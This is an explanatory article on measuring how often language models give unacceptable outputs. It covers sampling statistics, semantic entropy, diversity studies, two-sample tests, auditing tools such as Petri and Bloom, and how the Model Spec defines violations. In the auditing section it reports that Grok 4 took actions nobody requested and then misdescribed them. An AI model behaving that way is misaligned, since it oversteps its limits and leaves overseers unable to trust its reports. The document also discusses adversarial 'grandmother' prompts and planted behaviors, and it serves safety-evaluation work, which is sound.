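# Measuring how often AI models produce acceptable and unacceptable outputs

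## Why one model gives many outputs, and why the rare ones matter

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user types a question, the model writes what comes next, usually with a random draw at every step. The same model can therefore answer the same question carefully one time and carelessly another. Developers train their models to make bad answers uncommon, but they rarely reduce the probability to zero.

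Estimating the probability that remains is part of AI safety evaluation, the testing of AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behavior. The statistics involved are older than language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft and the frequency of faults in high-volume manufacturing, where the events of interest are also important and hard to observe.

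### From tokens to whole responses

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The prompt is everything the model is given before it starts to answer, which in a chat includes the developer's instructions and all the earlier turns. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

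The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything that came before it. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₖ:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Researchers call this kind of generation autoregressive because each step depends on the output of earlier steps. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a possible next token with its probability, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete response.

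A small tree shows how this works. Suppose a user asks, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?" and the model's answers are only two tokens long. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, so any answer that allows it is unacceptable. The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (0.90) | never (0.80) | 0.720 | acceptable |
| No (0.90) | don't (0.20) | 0.180 | acceptable |
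| Well (0.09) | no (0.90) | 0.081 | acceptable |
| Well (0.09) | yes (0.10) | 0.009 | unacceptable |
| Yes (0.01) | sure (0.60) | 0.006 | unacceptable |
| Yes (0.01) | safely (0.40) | 0.004 | unacceptable |

The six probabilities add up to 1. Those of the three unacceptable responses add up to 0.019, so the model gives dangerous advice about once in every 53 answers. Almost half of that 0.019 comes from a response whose first token, "Well", looks harmless.

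This sum is easy to do by hand for six leaves, but a real model has too many possible responses to add up. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ different ten-token responses, and most answers are far longer. Nearly all the work in this field therefore relies on sampling or on methods that search a small part of the tree.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

The probabilities in the tree also depend on a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The software divides these scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and a higher one shifts it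 toward the unlikely tokens.

In the bleach example, halving the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of an unacceptable answer from 1.9% to about 0.024%. Doubling it to 2 raises the probability to about 13%. In a real test, Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random, so a given prompt always produces the same output. A temperature of 0 is meant to do this. In the example, the greedy answer is always "No, never". A tester who used greedy decoding would give this model full marks on the question, although at temperature 1 it gives dangerous advice to about 2% of the people who ask.

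In practice the randomness is hard to remove. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Many recent models do not let users lower the temperature to reduce this variation. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. An error message in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction on a GPT-5 model.

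### Which prompt arrives, and which response comes back

What a user sees depends on two separate draws. The first is the prompt, which comes from the input distribution. This distribution gives the probability of each prompt, and people send some prompts very often and others almost never. The second is the response, which comes from the output distribution defined by the tree of possible answers to that prompt.

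Researchers have often varied either the prompt or the random sampling of outputs while holding the other fixed. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to 0, which made their models deterministic, and drew random prompts from several artificial distributions. They wanted to estimate the probability that a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice, and they picked target tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Nazeri and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and asked how likely the model was to answer it harmfully.

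Neither approach is enough to decide whether a model is safe to release. In a deterministic test, the model passes the bleach question outright. Studying the bleach question alone doesn't show how many people will ask it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety testing has focused heavily on inputs. Testers collect varied prompts or search for adversarial ones, then draw only one or a few outputs for each.

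### Query risk, failure rate and worst-query risk

Three quantities recur throughout this work, and all of them require a judge, which is a person, program or model that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable under a stated rule. Let h(x, y) equal 1 if the judge finds response y to prompt x unacceptable, and 0 otherwise.

The query risk of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response to it is unacceptable. It is the sum that the bleach example worked out by hand, taken over every possible response y:

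r(x) = Σ p(y | x) × h(x, y)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity the elicitation probability.

The failure rate is the query risk averaged over an input distribution. If D(x) is the probability that prompt x arrives, then, summing over all prompts:

R = Σ D(x) × r(x)

Because these rates tend to be small, researchers often give them per 100,000 responses. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports one kind of misbehavior in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in real use, or about one in 2,800.

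The worst-query risk is the largest query risk among n prompts:

W = max { r(x₁), r(x₂), …, r(xₙ) }

To see how the three differ, imagine a model that only ever receives three prompts. Again the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Share of traffic | Query risk | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | 95% | 0.00001 | 0.0000095 |
| Can I mix bleach and vinegar? | 4.9% | 0.019 | 0.0009310 |
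| My grandmother mixed bleach and vinegar. How much of each? | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.0003000 |

The contributions add up to a failure rate of 0.00124, or 124 per 100,000 responses. The worst-query risk among the three prompts is 0.30.

Which prompt a developer should fix first depends on which of these two figures matters more to them. Three quarters of all failures come from the plain bleach question, because it is fairly common, so a developer who wanted fewer failures overall would start there. The grandmother prompt is much more likely to produce an unacceptable answer each time someone sends it. Someone who tried it ten times would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one. A developer worried about deliberate misuse would therefore start with this prompt, even if ordinary users rarely type it.

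The failure rate also depends heavily on the input distribution. If a tester gives the three prompts equal weight in a test set, the average query risk is 0.106, or about 10,600 per 100,000. That is about 86 times the same model's rate in real use. A failure rate therefore means very little without its input distribution.

Worst-query risk also depends on how many prompts arrive. A sample of 100 prompts from this traffic has a less than 10% chance of including the grandmother prompt, so the worst-query risk is usually 0.019. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes it, and the worst-query risk is then 0.30. Worst-query risk therefore tends to be higher in larger deployments, even if nothing about the model or its users changes.

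### What scale does to a small probability

Small risks matter more because so many people use these models. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's models have more than one billion active users. If each of them sent one message a day, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand unacceptable outputs daily.

The harm depends on the kind of failure. A thousand rude replies a day are a nuisance, but even one response with instructions for making dangerous chemicals could be catastrophic. Jones and colleagues are more concerned with failures of the second kind, for which the important quantity is the probability that at least one occurs.

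The probability of at least one failure is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures. If a model answers n queries a day, each with a probability ε of failing, the expected number of failures is nε. If the responses are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of failure on each, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. About 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

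Angell and colleagues run the two together. In a footnote using these same numbers, they treat 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ as approximately equal to nε, and conclude that the model would on average produce "at least one harmful output each day". The approximation is good only while nε is well below 1:

| Queries, each with a risk of one in a million | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
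| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The slip does not weaken their larger argument, because at billions of queries a day failures are practically certain by either calculation. It would matter for a smaller service, or for a much rarer and more serious failure.

When prompts differ, each has its own query risk r(x), and the chance of at least one failure across n prompts is 1 − (1 − r(x₁)) × … × (1 − r(xₙ)). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. For 1,000 messages in the proportions of the three-prompt example, the expected number of failures is 1.24 and the aggregate risk is about 73%.

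The expected number of failures is the same whether or not they cluster, but the chance of at least one depends on clustering. If a risky prompt spreads on social media and thousands of people paste it in on the same afternoon, failures will cluster. If ten failures occur on one day in ten and none on the others, the average is still one a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is only 10%.

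### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Safety tests are far smaller than this traffic. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. Even if its prompts matched real use perfectly, a test of 1,000 outputs would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million responses. More realistic prompts would not help much because the test is too small.

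Part of the difficulty is that a test returns a yes or a no for each output, while the quantity of interest is a probability. A thousand acceptable answers to one prompt are what a tester would expect from a query risk of zero, and also from a query risk of one in a million. They would turn up about nine times in ten even if the query risk were one in 10,000. (Confidence bounds, which are limits computed from the samples, state how large a risk such a result can rule out.)

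Angell and colleagues found that testing a model with one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, without adding any wording designed to get around a model's training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, so the two looked equally safe. The researchers then drew 10,000 responses to every request at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% with greedy decoding to 17.9% with repeated sampling.

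These larger percentages need some care, because one wrong label among 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as failed. The judge was a language model. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only harmless responses would still count as failures, by the same arithmetic as before. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and these mistakes distort the count more when failures are rarer.

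## Sampling outputs and describing their range

Angell and colleagues knew what to look for because every request in their test set was harmful. A developer with a new model often has no list of what to look for, so the first practical step is to sample a varied set of outputs and identify the kinds it contains before counting any one kind.

### Planning the sample

With a fixed total number of responses, using more prompts leaves fewer responses to each. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 short questions, eight times each, which is enough to show a model's usual answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots.

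A type of answer that makes up 5% of a model's responses has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and a 92% chance in fifty. A tester needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a type that makes up 1%.

Sampling settings can prevent some outputs from appearing in a sample. Jiang and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, at 0.9. At each step, the software ranks the possible tokens by probability, keeps just enough of the top ones to reach a total of 0.9, and draws from those. In the bleach and vinegar example, this leaves "No" as the only possible first token, so the 1.9% of answers that are dangerous never appear. The results are badly misleading unless the product runs with the same setting.

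A model may also run with different settings from the ones a tester requests. Parikh reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and found that 47 of the 105 connections ignored a request for temperature 0. Of 25 models that let users switch off reasoning before the answer, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning than without it.

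The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, should also match the one in the real product. Anthropic built an add-on for its auditing tool Petri that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the real software around it.

When a model works as an agent, using tools such as web search over many steps, the unit to sample is the whole run, because two runs can end with the same message even if the model deleted a file in only one of them. Some situations also need more repeats than others. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used *Bloom*, a tool that writes and runs test conversations about one chosen behavior, to repeat each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behavior, but could vary from one repeat to the next for those in between.

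Every output is worth saving with its date, provider and exact model name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier audit of four models, three of which were no longer available under the same name or through the same access path.

### Grouping responses by meaning

Responses can differ in every sentence and still give the same answer, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group them by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They put two responses in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. A language model or a smaller specialized program judges each pair.

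Suppose a user asks for a cleaning recipe with bleach and vinegar, and a tester draws ten responses. The counts are invented.

| Group | Responses | Share p | p × ln(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains that the mixture gives off chlorine gas | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Warns about the gas but says a little is fine outdoors | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Gives a recipe with no warning | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

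The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column:

H = Σ p × ln(1/p) = 0.802

Raising e to this power gives the effective number of groups, which here is 2.23. Three equally common groups would give 3, and ten responses in one group would give 1. If the tester had counted each different wording as a separate answer, the result would have been 10.

This version of semantic entropy needs only the sampled text. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that uses the model's token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well. They wanted to catch answers that are wrong and change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They drew ten responses per question from models of the LLaMA 2 generation. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

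Entropy has serious limits as a safety measure. If the counts in the table were swapped, so that seven responses gave the recipe and one refused, H would still be 0.802. A model that gave the recipe all ten times would have an entropy of zero, just like one that always refused. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit consistent errors. Rare groups also have little effect on entropy. A second group with a probability of one in a million raises the effective number of groups from 1 to about 1.000015. The list of groups and their shares is therefore more useful than entropy alone, but it can be incomplete. If the true shares were those in the table, ten samples would miss the third group about 35% of the time.

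The rule for grouping responses also affects the result. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) drew ten responses to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten fell into a single group for 40% of the questions when the rule compared overlapping word pairs, and for 79% when it compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

### Refusal, partial compliance and full compliance

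For requests that a model should refuse, a simpler profile is often enough. It gives the shares of responses that refuse, partly help and fully help, which are 70%, 20% and 10% in the example. Unlike entropy, this profile changes if the model becomes more willing to help. The profile makes less sense for ordinary requests, where a refusal may be the failure.

Gupta and colleagues use a similar profile. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and they sort the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the judge's scores agreed with theirs most consistently at the low and high ends, so the medium share of such a profile is the least trustworthy.

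### Spread in an embedding space

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over all pairs of responses shows how tightly the responses cluster, without anyone having to divide them into groups.

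The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. It is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity table's eigenvalues, each divided by the number of outputs. If similarity were 1 within each group of the bleach example and 0 between groups, the Vendi score would be 2.23, the same as before.

Real embeddings put answers to the same prompt much closer together than that. If the similarity between groups is 0.7, the Vendi score falls to about 1.6 and the average similarity over all 45 pairs rises to 0.85. One response in ten gave a recipe for chlorine gas, but a tester who saw only those two figures might conclude that the model had little more than one kind of answer.

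### How varied the outputs of aligned models are

Recent studies mostly find that aligned models, those trained to be helpful and avoid harm, give a narrow range of answers, but the studies differ on how narrow that range is.

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

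That last comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

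One-word answers avoid the problem because a program can check whether they are identical. When Parikh asked the 105 models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using the first answers that American undergraduates gave in a study from around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

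Training accounts for much of the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The Vendi score was about 3.4 for the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and about 1.8 for the finished assistants. A version that learned to reason by imitating two other models lost 62% of its diversity (the average distance between embeddings) during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training on example answers. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% at that stage and another 23% when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Liu, by contrast, found that training on such pairs caused most of the narrowing in one family of models and very little in another. The amount of narrowing probably depends more on how developers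 carry out a stage than on which stage it is.

Some of this narrowing is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they looked only at correct outputs. The share was 83% on a test of following precise instructions but only 38% on a test of short programming problems, so most of the loss on the programming test came from the removal of wrong answers.

These studies reveal little about rare failures, because 50 samples per prompt are far too few to catch them. A model's outputs can look almost uniform in a diversity study even if it occasionally gives a harmful answer.

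### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

A developer with a new version of a model may want to know whether its outputs have changed at all. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel k, a rule that gives a similarity for any two responses. For one prompt, with y and y′ drawn from the first model P and z and z′ from the second model Q:

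MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here E means the average over random draws. If the models are the same, responses are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

If the kernel is 1 when two responses fall in the same group and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' shares of responses in each group. If the old model's shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model's are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the MMD is 0.3² + 0² + 0.3² = 0.18.

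To judge whether 0.18 is large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the responses, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the value. With ten responses from each model, about 26% of shuffles give 0.18 or more, so the result could easily be due to chance, even though the share of full recipes appears to have risen from 10% to 40%. With 100 responses from each model in the same proportions, only a few shuffles in a million would give 0.18 or more.

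In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to other developers' models were serving them unaltered. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to agents, comparing which tool a model picks when several would do the same job.

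A significant difference does not prove that a provider has swapped the model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the MMD can be quite large even between copies of the same model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from drift, in which a model keeps its name while its configuration changes. Drift is hard to judge without a baseline for sampling noise. Parikh compared pooled answers collected from 41 models about three months apart and found a difference of 0.031 bits per category, but two random halves of the same data differed by 0.028.

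A significant difference doesn't mean that the new version is worse, since a change of tone alone can cause one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) addresses safety more directly by comparing the two versions' scores for a chosen behavior, such as toxicity. The test works like a series of bets on how the scores will differ. It starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm if the total reaches 20, which would happen at most 5% of the time if nothing had changed. This limit holds even if the tester checks the result after every prompt. The tester can also set a tolerance for small shifts. Almost all of these tests would still miss a new failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

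### Searching for unknown failures

Random samples show mostly typical behavior. To find unusual failures, researchers use other models to search for them.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses an auditor model to hold whole conversations with the model under test. It comes with 181 seed instructions, each a short description of a situation to explore, such as several AI agents colluding. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. It can go back and try a different approach if a conversation leads nowhere. Judge models then score the transcripts. Staff who read the transcripts from xAI's Grok 4 found that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the auditor asked.

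For a more focused search, researchers describe a behavior in words and train an investigator model to write prompts that make another model show it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports success rates above 80% with single prompts. Training is harder when the behavior is very rare, because almost every attempt gets no reward. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from the research lab Transluce describes one remedy, in which a second model proposes outputs. This gives a lower bound on the behavior's probability, and the investigator can learn from small improvements in that bound.

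Testers can also draw on real transcripts. They can embed the conversations, cluster them and read a few from each cluster, paying special attention to small or strange clusters. This can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to describe, but clusters tend to follow topics, so a rare fault may go unnoticed inside a large one. Docent, a Transluce tool also covered in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, instead starts from a description of a behavior such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It then writes detailed rules for recognizing that behavior across many transcripts.

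These searches can also miss behaviors. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models in which researchers planted behaviors, to measure how often this happens. Investigators did best with tools that only send prompts and read replies, but their success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the target model. Failing to find a behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

### Why a discovery is not a frequency

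A successful search proves that a behavior can occur, provided the judge labeled the output correctly. It doesn't measure how often the model fails, because it selects prompts that are likely to produce failures.

Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could bring out the behavior, which it calls "largely arbitrary". Version 2.0 added 70 seeds to the earlier 111. If ten of the earlier seeds always produced some behavior and no other seed ever did, the addition would lower the measured rate from 9.0% to 5.5% without any change in the model.

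Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering behaviors and Bloom for measuring them. But Bloom's scenarios are also designed to elicit the behavior, so its figures apply to those scenarios and not to ordinary use. The researchers say the true prevalence is generally unknown. Results also depend on which model plays the user. GPT-5 barely elicited one planted trait that other models elicited easily.

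A search that finds a risky prompt doesn't measure D(x), the probability that the prompt arrives in real use, so the search result alone can't be used to estimate how often the prompt will cause failures. Suppose the prompt has a query risk of 0.3 and the service receives a billion messages a day. If one message in a billion is this prompt, it causes a failure about every three days. If one message in a thousand is this prompt, it causes 300,000 failures a day.

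## Defining and grading unacceptable outputs

A failure rate depends on the judge's verdict h(x, y) as much as on the sampling. Two testers can grade the same 10,000 responses and report different failure rates, even if both count correctly, because they disagree about which responses are unacceptable. Testers therefore have to define the unacceptable set before they count failures.

### Unacceptable behavior and poor performance

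In *Learning with catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He treated catastrophes separately from reward, the ordinary score for doing a task well, and no amount of reward makes up for a catastrophe. A system therefore gets two results: its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

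Christiano would label a record of a system's behavior catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that people had a right to expect it to handle. A commenter on his post explained that if the label depended only on outcomes, no system could be safe, because some environment would produce the bad outcome whatever the system did. By the same reasoning, if a user mixes bleach and vinegar after a clear warning, that is not evidence that the model failed.

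*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses a related idea of Christiano's called acceptability. Any definition of it has to meet two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average must be good enough, so anything truly dangerous has to count as unacceptable. Requiring a model to always behave acceptably must also not make a hard problem much harder, so not every error can count as unacceptable. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting are therefore acceptable, but deceiving people might not be.

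This complicates the bleach example. If the model answers "Yes, sure" because it has the chemistry wrong, the answer is an honest mistake, which Hubinger's definition treats as poor performance. A company that sells a chatbot would be unlikely to agree, because the user is exposed to the same gas whether or not the mistake was honest. Hubinger was mainly worried about models that pursue the wrong goals, and applying his definition requires someone to distinguish errors from intentions, whereas most product tests assess only what the model wrote or did.

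Hubinger also turned acceptability into a penalty that training could reduce. A strengthened version of the model, with people involved at least at the beginning, acts as an adversary. It describes a class of inputs, α, on which the model is likely to behave unacceptably. The penalty is

L = P(x fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on x | x fits α)

where x is an input from real use. The strengthened model estimates both probabilities. In an earlier version, which followed a proposal by Christiano, the penalty was simply 1 or 0 for each description. Hubinger changed it because failures matter more on inputs that are more likely to come up.

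In the three-prompt example, the description "mentions a grandmother who mixed bleach and vinegar" gives a penalty of 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003. The broader description "mentions bleach and vinegar" gives 0.05 × 0.0246 = 0.00123, which is almost the whole failure rate. So although the theory starts from behavior that must never happen, its penalty is a weighted probability much like R.

Acceptable behavior throughout training can't establish that a model will never behave unacceptably in deployment. Hubinger considers a simple case in which a model has behaved acceptably in all n training steps and will take m more steps in deployment under identical conditions. If every failure probability was equally plausible at the start, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in deployment is m / (m + n + 1). This is about one half if m and n are equal and large, and 99.9% if deployment is a thousand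 times longer than training. If a deployment is defined as failed only after d unacceptable steps, the chance of failure falls to roughly the original chance raised to the power d, so for d = 2, one half becomes one quarter.

### Where developers draw the line

Hubinger's scheme works only if the line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs is clear enough for a model to learn. Developers draw this line in long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. This version groups its guidance for models under five values: stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting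 firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A judge can answer yes or no to whether an output crosses a firm boundary, but foreseeable consequences are a matter of degree.

The Spec's ranking of instructions is more useful to testers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, has five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers, then those from users, then guidelines, which context is enough to override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The "red-line principles" are also the same. They rule out using the models for biological weapons, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance,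 among other things.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the levels into hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. A tester could treat a broken hard rule as unacceptable and a broken default as poor performance, which would come close to Christiano's division. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, so a model that does nothing will usually satisfy them. Under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict.

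Because of this ranking, a judge often needs the prompt as well as the response to reach a verdict, so h(x, y) depends on both. An unprompted insult breaks one of the defaults, but OpenAI generally wants the model to comply when a user asks to be roasted. However, a user's request doesn't make it acceptable for the model to help make a bomb.

The Spec covers the model's behavior, while OpenAI's separate usage policies cover what people may do with its products. A user can break the policies with outputs that look harmless, such as a thousand polite messages for a scam, and a judge that grades one message at a time would pass them all.

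Other testers use a ready-made list of hazards. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard classify prompts and responses under predefined risk taxonomies (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*). Guardrail models are smaller models that decide whether to block, escalate or allow an output. A taxonomy lets testers report a separate rate for each hazard. This is much more informative than a pooled rate, since 124 failures per 100,000 could be 124 rude replies, or 123 rude replies and one recipe for a nerve agent. But a list of topics doesn't separate mild cases from severe ones within a topic, so a useful label also needs to include severity.

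### Where the line moves or stays unclear

The October 2026 revision changed what counts as a violation. According to Mowshowitz, the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The same agent could therefore have different failure rates on the same tasks under the two versions. The revision also added a root-level rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation or a test, so a model that deletes files because it thinks the computer is fake breaks the rule even if it is right.

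OpenAI has met the same problem in its own measurements. With its March 2026 post, it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Newer models complied more often. OpenAI believes most of this improvement is real, but a small part comes from measuring older models against more recent policies. It also usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave zero to three months later, so some violations are expected. A reported rate should therefore include the date of the rules as well as the name of the model.

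The rules leave other cases unsettled. OpenAI's usual reasons for updating the Spec include ambiguities, where reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior. To reduce ambiguity, the company adds short examples of compliant and non-compliant responses, often to hard prompts near a decision boundary. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples fail to do this because their answers are "overdetermined", meaning several considerations point the same way. He also notes that the five values often conflict.

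One passage he quotes concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility "when appropriate", but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Refusing outright would clearly violate this passage, but it is much less clear whether sending the email without comment would. Two careful judges could disagree, so a tester who needs a rate for this behavior would have to add a more precise rule.

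Mowshowitz also regrets a change to the Spec's list of risks. The 2025 version separated misaligned goals, such as deleting every file when a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop", from execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose. The new version groups both as failures that originate with the model. This makes little difference when counting harm to users, but it removes roughly the distinction that Hubinger's definition depends on, between an honest mistake and something worse, so testers who care about that distinction will have to record it themselves.

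### Sets, scores and thresholds

Nazeri and colleagues use the simplest formal definition, the set Λ of all unacceptable responses up to some maximum length. Since nobody can list its members, a judge defines the set by deciding whether each response belongs to it. The judge may be a program that looks for banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

A graded score keeps more information. The judge rates each response on a scale, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a response counts as unacceptable. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a scale for each kind of behavior, from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. A response could score +1 for politeness and −1 for safety. A model's overall score for a behavior is the average over its outputs:

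B = Σ p(y | x) × B(y)

Their theory assumes that a correct score exists for every sentence and, for simplicity, samples one sentence at a time.

The ten sampled responses about a cleaning recipe show how much the choice matters. The scores here are invented.

| Group | Responses | Strict yes/no | Harm score, 0 to 1 | Safety score, −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains the danger | 7 | acceptable | 0 | +1 |
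| Warns but says a little is fine outdoors | 2 | unacceptable | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gives a recipe with no warning | 1 | unacceptable | 1 | −1 |

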